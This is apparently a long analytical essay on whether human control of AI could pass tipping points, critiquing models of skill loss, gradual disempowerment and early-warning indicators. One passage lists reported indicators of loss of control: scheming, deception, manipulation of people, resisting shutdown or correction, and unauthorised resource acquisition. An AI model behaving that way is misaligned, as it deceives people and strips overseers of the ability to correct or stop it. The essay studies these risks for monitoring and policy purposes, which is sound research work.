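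O'Brien and colleagues tested a machine-learning method on monthly data. One version gave an alarm for 92% of the records that were approaching a fold, but also for 80% of those that were not. They had 44 records of the first kind and 242 of the second, and with that mix, five out of six alarms would be false. A researcher who looked only at the 44 would think the method worked very well.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings identified this bias in 2012 and compared it to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. They simulated systems with no approaching threshold and picked out the ones that had shifted by chance. Common warning statistics gave more false alarms in these than in the simulations as a whole. A run of shocks that happens to carry a system over the boundary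 can look like slow recovery, so anyone who studies only systems known to have tipped will find too many warnings. Experiments with controls and repeats, such as those at Peter Lake, avoid the problem because the researchers choose the lakes before they know the outcome.

### What people could measure for AI

O'Brien and colleagues recommend measuring an ecosystem's stability directly, without assuming that it is near a fold. That advice also suits human control of AI, because nobody knows whether a fold exists there. If organisations are taking longer and longer to correct their AI systems' mistakes, they have reason to act whether or not a threshold is near.

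The closest counterpart to the recovery rate is the time people take to detect and correct an error. A hospital or bank could plant known errors in the output of its AI systems and record how long its staff took to find and fix half of them. It could keep the planted errors equally difficult every year, which would make changes in response time easier to interpret than they are for real incidents, which vary widely. The organisation would also need to measure how well its staff perform without AI, for instance by having them work without it for a day. If it used one AI system to check another, it could correct errors faster every year while its staff lost the ability to correct them on their own.

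The Institute for Security and Technology's report of February 2026 proposes watching the AI systems instead. It adapts a method called Indications and Warning, which intelligence agencies use to track threats. An "indicator" is a kind of behaviour that could signal loss of control, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend
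- manipulation of people
- deception
- behaviour that protects the system from shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in the system's behaviour

The report says that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in real use. It then defines a scale of warning levels.

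| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | no indications |
| 1 | indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | consistent patterns across different deployments or uses |
| 4 | widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | failure of control mechanisms and corrective measures, with harm at scale |

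A shared scale lets companies and governments agree on a response to each level before they reach it, as the Peter Lake team did with its stopping rule. But the lower levels depend on the number of reported incidents, which rises with the number of systems in use and how carefully people look for problems. If the use of AI grew tenfold, the level could rise even though people were correcting errors as quickly as before. The level could also stay at 2 for years while the staff who supervise AI lost their skills. Only level 5 considers whether corrections work, and by then it is too late for a warning. The Institute could fix this by including correction times and staff performance without AI in the lower levels.

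A general loss of control would be hard to foresee even with good measures, and even if no AI system hid anything or behaved differently when tested. The researchers fertilised Peter Lake in nine summers, and learned by repeating the experiment that the colour of the water mattered. People can't rerun the spread of AI. Once every country and industry uses it, they may also have no comparison like Paul Lake. For now, organisations that use little AI could serve as one.

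Comparing many places at once can partly make up for a short record. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that the way algae varied across a lake gave warning signs before a bloom. Researchers could similarly compare hundreds of hospitals in the same year. The comparison would be less informative if the hospitals all relied on the same few AI suppliers, because one supplier's new model could change correction times at many of them at once.

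The length of the record is the hardest limit to overcome. When a recovery rate λ is estimated from a system's response to random shocks over a time T, the typical error, as a fraction of the true rate, is about √(2/(λT)). Reducing the error to 20% requires a record 50 times as long as the recovery time 1/λ (λT = 50). In the fold equation, that is 25 time units at r = 0, 58 at r = −0.30 and more than 260 at r = −0.38. If r falls by 0.01 per time unit, only about 8 units remain between r = −0.30 and the fold. Measuring more often hardly helps, because readings taken close together mostly repeat the same information.

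For a process that recovers in three days, such as correcting routine errors in software, 50 recovery times is five months. Planting errors could shorten this, because a deliberate disturbance stands out from the background. But a profession might need five years to rebuild lost skills, and watching it for 50 recovery times would take 250 years. Nobody could safely shorten the measurement by disabling a court system or a power grid and timing its recovery.

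## Human skill and delegated work: a two-state model of dependence on AI

If a profession needs years to rebuild a lost skill, people could be stuck with the AI systems that replaced them even though they could switch those systems off. How long they would be stuck depends on how fast they relearn and whether they stop delegating for long enough. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this problem with two equations. They conclude that human skill collapses once AI passes a critical level of capability, and that the collapse is practically irreversible. The equations support the first conclusion only for some starting points, and the second only if people keep delegating.

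### Skill and delegation as a feedback loop

The model has two changing quantities. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The forcing is K, the capability of AI on the same scale as H. If everyone delegates to the same extent, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first term in the equation for H is learning, at a rate set by α. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they still do themselves. They also learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing, for instance through schools. The second term is forgetting, which has a rate set by β and increases with delegation. In the equation for D, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others are delegating (δ).

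These terms create a feedback loop in which delegation erodes skill, the loss of skill widens the gap between people and AI, and the wider gap makes delegation more attractive. For any K below 1, the model has two stable states, an autonomous one with full skill and no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) and a dependent one with no skill and full delegation (H = 0, D = 1). It also has a saddle between them, a resting point that the system approaches from some directions and leaves in others. The boundary between the two basins of attraction runs through the saddle.

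With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the saddle is at about H = 0.77 and D = 0.27 when K is 0.5. When K is 0.85, it is at H = 0.94 and D = 0.09, much closer to the autonomous state. Better AI therefore shrinks the basin in which people keep their skills. At K = 1 the saddle reaches the autonomous state, and that state stops being stable.

### Why the simulated threshold is near 0.85

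Park and colleagues looked for the collapse by simulating 100 people with some random variation, 50 times at each of 50 levels of K. The final average capability was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The fall was steepest near 0.85, and this threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the model's rates were changed.

The autonomous state exists until K = 1, so its disappearance can't explain a collapse at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse to random fluctuations that push people over the boundary, which is called noise-induced tipping. The outcome also depends on where people start. Everyone in the simulation begins with a capability of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their tasks. With γ equal to δ, delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H, so at K = 0.9 it grows from the start and this population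 becomes dependent. With the same AI, a population that starts with a capability of 0.95 and delegates 2% of its tasks immediately delegates less and keeps its skills.

The figure of 0.85 therefore describes one population, not a general limit on how capable AI can safely become. From the simulation's starting point, the two equations alone, without randomness, switch from recovery to collapse at about K = 0.75. The simulation's figure is probably higher because it also assumes that AI can do only 70% of tasks, and the paper finds that a narrower scope raises the threshold.

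K is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts, and cap each ratio at 1. This gives a K of 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, so on this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. They treat these values as upper bounds because a high exam score doesn't mean that AI can do the job. The cap also hides the case that matters most in their model, in which AI is better than any expert and no autonomous state is stable.

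### What the deskilling studies measured

The paper takes its forgetting rates from four bodies of research.

| Skill | Reported decline | Exposure | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in the bowel | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way without GPS | about 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying without automation | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

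Each fit adjusts one number to match one observation, so it would have matched any observation. The underlying studies also measured different things.

The mathematics figure comes from a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors. According to Park and colleagues, students who could use GPT-4 freely during four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had it. Because the students were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the AI caused the difference. But they were still learning the material, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten something they once knew. A third group, whose version gave hints without answers, did no worse than the controls. That result fits the idea that people learn from the work they do themselves, but it gives little information about β.

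Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator. They treat this as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. They also say that pilots keep their manual skills well, although one of the two studies they cite for this is subtitled "flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". Their navigation figure is weaker still, because they treat a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory as a 30% decline.

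The colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues has attracted the most attention. It compared colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that across 19 endoscopists and 1,443 of these colonoscopies, the share that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' cautious conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. Sánchez also notes that the study only compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed.

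The doctors were still using AI in other examinations at the time of this decline, although Park and colleagues describe it as happening "when the AI is removed". Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out this discrepancy in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* and suggest that the effect might fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. Their Norwegian trial tested performance after withdrawal. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

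| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish study's central estimate but not a smaller one, and the two studies counted different growths. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it, in which case the model would predict little loss. The inexperienced doctors might have gained skill through practice during the trial, which ran from late 2021 to mid-2025, and this could hide some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

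Other studies tend to support the same conclusion. In a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results from doctors who trained with AI, though they followed only six doctors. Doctors may well detect less for a time when they switch between working with and without AI, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

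### School test scores and the internet

The paper's main statistical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. In place of D, they used the share of people who use the internet. Three shared parameters accounted for 94.6% of the variation.

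These scores are weak evidence about AI because almost no pupils were using chatbots during those years. Internet use is also a poor measure of delegated mathematics, since having 97% of a country's people online does not mean that machines do 97% of its school mathematics. Many other things changed over the same period. The OECD average fell by 28 points, including 17 between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools.

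The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Scores differ far more between countries than they change within one, and three shared parameters cannot produce those differences. The model presumably starts each country at its own first score, which would explain much of the variation without any effect from internet use. The rival exponential decay model had to estimate a separate starting level for every country, and the statistical comparison penalised it for the extra parameters.

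None of this tests for two states, because a smooth decline could also occur in a system with only one. Park and colleagues accept the general point, writing that the data so far back up the model's decay rates "but not its structural predictions (bistability, critical thresholds)". Even the claim about decay rates overstates the evidence, given how differently the four declines arose.

### How long would recovery take?

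The claim of irreversibility depends on how slowly people relearn from nothing. When H = 0 and nothing is delegated, capability grows at a rate of αε. Park and colleagues take the recovery time to be 1/(αε). With ε = 0.01, this is 100/α, or 2,000 time units at their baseline α. Their discussion section says a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

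This calculation treats the initial rate as if it never changed, but in the equation relearning compounds. The more skill people regain, the faster they learn. With D = 0, the time to get from no skill to a level h is:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε))

For half of full capability (h = 0.5) and ε = 0.01, this gives about 4.6/α, or 92 time units instead of 2,000. The paper's sensitivity analysis supports the shorter figure, with recovery times of 77.8 units at ε = 0.01 and 28.0 at ε = 0.25. The equation reproduces both times if people start with a capability of 0.01 and recover to 0.5. Losing the skill takes longer than regaining it, since capability needs 154 units to fall from 1 to 0.01 under full delegation at the baseline forgetting rate.

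Weaker schools and fewer teachers would lower ε, but that would delay recovery less than the paper suggests. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only about 2.3/α to the recovery time, whereas the paper's estimate, 1/(αε), would grow tenfold. Dependence becomes an absorbing state only if ε is exactly zero, meaning nobody can relearn the skill.

The length of 4.6/α in years is unknown. Park and colleagues set α to 1 when they fitted the four declines, so those fits give no estimate of how fast people relearn. Their only estimate of α, 0.013, comes from the school scores. If its time unit is a year, recovery would take about 350 years. That doesn't support the claim about centuries, because at the forgetting rate from the same fit, 0.004, a decade of complete delegation would remove only 4% of people's capability, so they would have little to recover from.

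### Why people might keep delegating

If relearning is not the main obstacle, dependence in the model must last because people keep delegating. In the dependent state people do no tasks themselves, so they learn nothing, however large α and ε are. They have no reason to stop delegating, because even a slightly useful AI is better than they are, so K would have to fall almost to zero before they preferred their own work. The system therefore has strong hysteresis in K, even though a skill can recover fairly quickly once people use it.

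The imitation term makes this more extreme. When δ is above zero, full delegation remains stable even at K = 0, where the AI can do nothing. Nobody would keep a useless tool only because their colleagues did, so that part of the irreversibility is an artefact of the equation. The effect of the skill gap is more realistic.

A temporary ban on AI would have to last until people have regained more than half their capability. Suppose a government bans AI when human capability is near zero, later allows AI with K = 0.9 again, and 2% of tasks return to AI at once. If people have regained only half their capability by then, they start delegating more and lose it again. Delegation is certain to fall only if their capability is above 0.92, which takes a time of about 7/α to reach. If AI is better than any expert (K above 1), no temporary ban is long enough, and only a continuing limit on delegation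 preserves the skill.

Such a ban would also do harm that the equations leave out, because people do the work badly while they relearn it. A hospital whose doctors had forgotten how to read scans could not easily tell its patients to accept missed tumours for several years while the doctors practised. It would be more likely to keep the AI and retrain a few doctors alongside it. Whether people are trapped thus depends heavily on who can require them to do without AI, and on who would be harmed while they relearn.

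### Skill loss and herding in financial markets

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, found a similar mechanism in a model of fund managers who each choose how much to rely on AI. The AI systems share training data and designs, so their mistakes partly overlap. A manager who departs from the common strategy and does badly risks being fired. When this career pressure rises past a critical level, cautious adoption stops being stable and managers move abruptly to near-universal use of AI.

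The model also includes skill loss. The longer managers rely on AI, the less accurate their own judgement becomes, so working without AI becomes a worse option than before. Career pressure must then fall well below the original threshold before they return to working without it. This gap is wider the faster they lose skill and the longer they have depended on AI.

Meng and Chen state a theorem that hysteresis cannot arise in a class of models where traders receive correlated signals and nothing about the traders accumulates over time. They acknowledge that different kinds of accumulating change, such as lost institutional knowledge or weakened balance sheets, could produce hysteresis, and that models outside the class may behave differently.

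Even for the class of models it covers, the theorem is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Before skill loss enters, the model already has two stable levels of adoption under the same intermediate career pressure. Managers who have moved to the high level should therefore stay there if the pressure falls slightly, just as x in the fold equation stays low after r rises a little. Nothing accumulates in either case. History would not matter only if managers always agreed on the same level in the same circumstances, and the theorem's four conditions do not include that assumption. A safer conclusion is that skill loss can widen hysteresis and make it grow with time.

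In Meng and Chen's simulations, the move to common reliance on AI takes about 8 years, and the return takes more than 15 after career pressure ends. The ratio depends on a rate of skill loss that they took from memory research and did not measure in fund managers. Their data on 10,957 investment firms show that portfolios have become somewhat more alike since 2016, but do not measure managers' judgement without AI. The model therefore explains how skill loss could trap an industry in reliance on AI, but adds no evidence that this has happened.

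### Mandatory practice

Both papers recommend that people regularly work without AI, much as mowing at Park Grass kept the grassland able to recover. Park and colleagues ran simulations at K = 0.9 of rules that set aside part of people's work for practice. The last column below shows where H would settle in their first equation if people delegated everything else that AI could do, taken as 70% of tasks.

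| Work reserved for practice | Simulated capability | Settling level |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The paper's main result is that 20% practice, or one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than no rule. People in the simulation began at 0.8 and ended at 0.31 with the rule and 0.16 without it, so even with the rule they lost more than half of their skill. Only 40% practice keeps them above half of full capability. With little or no practice, the simulated values are well above the levels where capability would eventually settle, probably because it was still falling when the simulation stopped after 200 steps. A small amount of practice may therefore mostly delay the loss.

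The equation also shows why larger amounts of practice work so much better. At the baseline rates, forgetting outpaces learning once people delegate more than α/(α + β) = 62.5% of their tasks. Without practice they delegate 70% and capability falls towards zero, but at 20% practice they delegate 56% and capability settles above zero. The amount of practice needed in a real profession depends on its ratio of β to α, which nobody knows.

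Random failures of the AI have a similar effect in the simulations, since people have to do the work themselves until it returns. When the AI failed a quarter of the time rather than never, final capability at K = 0.9 rose from 0.13 to 0.35. Planned practice would be safer than relying on breakdowns. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly manually during quiet parts of a flight, and Meng and Chen propose regular "fire drills" for fund managers. In their simulations, limiting the weight managers give AI to 70% reduced market volatility by 26%, more than any other single measure they tried.

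People may be better off losing some skills. Few people regret that calculators replaced long division, and time saved on one task can go into another. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that total capability can rise, but only while AI is good at one and poor at the other. For human control of AI, total capability matters less than whether people keep the skills they need to supervise it. Doctors who no longer search for polyps may remain in control of the decision if they spend the time learning to recognise when the software is wrong, but they need to keep practising the search if that is the only way they can judge the software.

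### A study that could find two states

The Norwegian trial is a starting point because it measured the same doctors before, during and after they used AI. Measuring skill repeatedly after AI is withdrawn would give an estimate of α, the rate that most affects how long recovery takes. A comparison group that never used AI would let researchers distinguish relearning from ordinary improvement with experience.

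To detect two states, researchers would need a fourth phase in which AI is available again and doctors decide how much to use it. They could randomly assign clinics to different lengths of withdrawal, so that doctors entered this phase with different levels of skill. If there are two states, clinics above some level of skill should keep delegation low, while those below it return to dependence. If there is only one, all the clinics should move towards the same mixture of skill and delegation.

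The software would have to stay the same throughout, as it did in Norway, because a better version raises K and could move the boundary. The researchers would also have to follow the clinics for several times as long as doctors take to relearn, or they might mistake slow convergence for two separate states, as happened at Cedar Creek. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, although comparing whole clinics would take more.

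Such a study should include doctors who have used AI since their training began. Experienced doctors who stop delegating can draw on skills they once had, but these newer doctors may never have learned them. A profession could therefore lose a skill as its experienced members retire, even if none of them forgot it.

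## States and economies that need people less: gradual disempowerment

When a profession loses a skill, someone outside it, such as an employer or a government, will usually want the skill back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this outside support too. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people. AI could end that need through a series of ordinary improvements, even if no AI system disobeyed its instructions or tried to seize power.

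### Why institutions have served people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not they demand it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, although people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it.

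The same holds for the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have to supply those things. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers and their wishes would have less effect on what firms produced. Competition would push firms to use AI this way, because those that kept close human supervision would be slower and more expensive. Students and employers also invest less in a skill when they expect that AI may soon replace it, which makes replacing it more attractive.

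States also depend on people to carry out orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can let a hated government fall. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove these limits on state power. Taxes on AI profits would also make a government less dependent on its citizens' earnings.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideas in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread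 partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

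Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result "effectively irreversible" because wages, votes, strikes and revolts would all have lost much of their force. In the past, even brutal regimes needed people to run them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but an automated state might survive such a failure. The argument is about who would still have the power to change course. It does not show that a threshold exists, and the paper lists tipping points among the questions that still need research.

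The early stages might look like success, because people could grow richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything, so rising wages would be a poor sign of safety.

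### When this would produce two stable states

Whether the loss has a tipping point depends on how well people can protect their roles as their influence declines. Let x be people's influence over institutions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The forcing, A, is the share of necessary work that AI could take over. People with influence can reserve some of that work for themselves, for instance with a law that requires human judges, and R(x) is the fraction they manage to reserve. If influence moves towards the share of work for which institutions still need people, then:

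dx/dt = 1 − A[1 − R(x)] − x

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the equation only illustrates the argument. Suppose first that protection weakens steadily as influence falls, with R(x) = x/2. Influence then settles at a single level for each value of A, and it recovers along the same path if A falls.

Alternatively, protection might hold until people have lost a lot of influence and then fail quickly, for example if the laws behind it need a majority in parliament. The function R(x) = x⁴/(x⁴ + 0.6⁴) has this shape.

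| Work AI could take over (A) | Influence, if protection weakens steadily | Influence, if protection fails quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.83 or 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In the last column, influence drops from 0.73 to 0.14 when A passes 0.86, and returns only when A falls below 0.72. The same feedback loop produces both the high and low states. While institutions need people, they invest in them, and people use the influence this gives them to stay needed. Once institutions need people less, people are less able to prevent further replacement.

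The evidence for each part of this picture is uneven.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State: people's influence over institutions | no agreed measure; labour's share of income is a partial one |
| Forcing: work that AI could take over | growing, but not measured on this scale |
| Feedback that keeps influence high | historical examples of states that needed their citizens |
| Feedback that keeps influence low | partial examples in oil states; assumed for AI |
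| Protection that fails quickly | assumed |

Labour's share of American income had not yet fallen noticeably in the figures that Kulveit and colleagues consulted in late 2024, but they forecast that it will.

### What oil states can show

Rentier states live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing what people earn. They are the closest existing case of governments that can do without their citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a government becomes freer of its citizens as it depends less on them. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped both countries become democracies after two generations.

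These examples support a link between being needed and having influence, but they don't show that the link is strong enough to create two stable states. Norway was a democracy long before companies found major oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it still is one, even with large oil revenues. That fits a two-state model in which the outcome depends on where a country starts. But Norway also kept taxing wages, so perhaps its government never stopped needing its citizens.

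A better test would follow countries whose oil revenue rose and later fell. The two-state model would gain support if, even given time for a slow recovery, citizens' influence returned only once revenue was far below the level at which that influence had declined, or didn't return at all. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

The comparison with oil states may also understate what AI could do. Oil money replaces taxes but not police officers, soldiers or clerks, and AI might replace all of them. On the other hand, a ruling family, a party or a group of generals still holds power in an oil state. Such states are examples of citizens losing influence over their rulers, not of everyone, including the rulers, losing control of AI.

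### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to disaster. Most writers on AI existential risk expect a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI system destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one abrupt event. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms could wear down society's resilience until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse.

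Her example is set in 2040. Forged images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but they make each other worse. For example, people who can't agree on basic facts will struggle to agree on how to defend a power grid.

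These harms wear down something close to what ecologists call ecological resilience, the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to another state. In the model where protection fails quickly, influence rests at 0.92 when A is 50% and at 0.83 when A is 80%, so a survey of people's influence would find only a small decline. But at 50% society recovers from any temporary shock, while at 80% a shock that pushes influence below 0.60 leads to lasting loss.

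With steady drift, if protection weakens in proportion to influence, people have lost two-thirds of their influence when A is 80%, but no temporary shock can make the loss permanently worse. Someone worried about drift should therefore watch the average level of influence and try to change its trend, while accumulated damage is better tracked by how completely institutions recover from each crisis, and limited by preventing failures from spreading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that minor failures can combine into catastrophe in complex, tightly connected systems such as highly optimised supply chains. Spare capacity and looser connections would help prevent this but would do little to stop a drift.

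Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but deliberately leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She shows how a collapse could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Her scenario ends in collapse, whereas in the one described by Kulveit and colleagues the economy may flourish while people lose their say in it. A collapse would be a catastrophe, but it might also stop the data centres, so it would not necessarily mean a lasting loss of control over AI.

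### The Silicon Boundaries

A University of Oxford project aims to identify such thresholds. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) adapt the idea of planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which human societies can safely operate. They define a Silicon Boundary as a threshold at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. They warn that crossing one may lead to "irreversible tipping points from which society cannot recover".

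The boundaries fall into nine categories:

- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion and connectedness
- political stability
- economic participation and distributional stability
- physical and mental health
- safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence
- financial stability and capital misallocation
- rights, consent and human dignity
- environmental sustainability

Several of the categories include loss of control. The security category includes AI agents that multiply faster than institutions can monitor or contain them, and the rights category includes systems that nobody can recall because they run across many computers with no single off switch.

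None of the thresholds has a measured value. Thomä and Caldecott drew up the categories from workshops, interviews and a review of research, and their first report lists the definitions and thresholds as "under preparation". Their chart for computing has question marks where their chart for climate change has a boundary of 1.5 °C. According to the project's website, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, the categories contain 45 individual boundaries, and work on usable thresholds is under way. The planned research includes scoring by experts, so some eventual values may rest on judgement.

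The definition also combines the level at which costs exceed benefits with the level at which feedback takes over, and the two can differ. A technology can do more harm than good and still be easy to withdraw. It can also bring large benefits right up to a tipping point, as AI would if wages kept rising until just before they collapsed. Someone who weighed costs against benefits each year would then have no warning.

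In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä says that social thresholds, unlike physical ones, can move. Good regulation and strong institutions push them further away, while weak institutions bring them closer. The threshold in the equation for influence can move too. If protection held until influence fell to about 0.5 instead of 0.6, people would keep most of their influence (0.92) even if AI could do all the work. But Thomä exaggerates the contrast with climate science. Governments negotiated the 1.5 and 2 °C limits as policy goals, and estimates of the warming that would tip the Atlantic circulation differ by several degrees.

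Movable thresholds are plausible but hard to test. If a country passed a proposed threshold and nothing happened, researchers could say either that the threshold was wrong or that the country had become more resilient. To tell these apart, they would have to state in advance which institutional changes move a threshold, and by how much.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both gradual accounts leave out the people who would object. He says they model only feedback that makes the risks worse, and treat society as passive while technology follows its own course. He thinks history suggests that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on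 strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and AI is already developing differently in each. Predictions of disaster might prevent it, if they alarm people enough to change course. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change caused by people expecting superhuman AI, before such AI exists.

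Kulveit and colleagues describe elections, strikes and protest as corrective forces, and Kasirzadeh includes temporary recoveries, so the claim that the two accounts contain only reinforcing feedback is a little too strong. But neither account shows that resistance would fail, which is an important gap.

The best reply is that people's power to resist depends on their being needed. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a revolt succeeds when soldiers refuse to shoot. The Luddites lost, but employers still needed workers, who could bargain again later. If AI could do nearly all the work, workers who lost a similar fight might not be able to bargain again. Countries that limited their use of AI to protect their citizens might also lose economic and military power to countries that did not.

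We can model resistance by adding a term to the equation that grows with both grievance and bargaining power, such as 0.5x(1 − x). This term is zero when people have lost nothing and when they have no influence left. In the version where protection fails quickly, resistance keeps influence at 0.87 even if AI can do all the work, provided people start with high influence. If they have already fallen into the low state, they stay there until A drops below 0.85. Someone still has to lower A, but this threshold is easier to reach than the 0.72 needed without resistance.

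On these assumptions, resistance could prevent the loss, as Jedlička argues, but would do much less to reverse it, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. This result depends on the strength of resistance, which nobody has measured. Jedlička presents his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a forecast. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest changed their course, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

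### Slow loss without a tipping point

Even if there is only one stable state, people may be unable to regain their influence. A system without hysteresis recovers when the forcing returns to its old level, but here the forcing is what AI can do. People can restrict the use of AI, but the knowledge of how to build it is hard to erase. In the steady version of the equation, influence would stay at 0.18 as long as AI could take over 90% of the work and people reserved no more of that work for themselves than the equation allows for.

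Past choices can also become too costly to undo, which economists call lock-in. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled on one gauge by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than 20 others in the United States. Once track, trains and stations share a gauge, no single company gains by changing it, even if another would have worked better. Similarly, a ministry that wanted human caseworkers back might find that its databases, contracts and courts were all set up for automated decisions. Switching back would cost even more if other ministries still used automated decisions.

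People may also lose influence faster than they can rebuild it. Suppose their influence halves every 5 years during the decline, while during recovery the gap between their current and original influence halves only every 50 years. After a decade of decline, they have a quarter of their original influence. Getting back to 90% then takes about 145 years, even though the equation has no second stable state and nothing prevents the recovery.

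Some measures would therefore be worthwhile whether or not a threshold exists. Governments could refuse to use AI systems that nobody can withdraw, let contracts expire unless officials renew them, and keep paper or human alternatives working in courts and benefit offices. People could adopt such rules with modest effort now, but might be unable to once they had lost most of their influence.

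## Groups of AI agents and AI takeover: long-lived states and states with no exit

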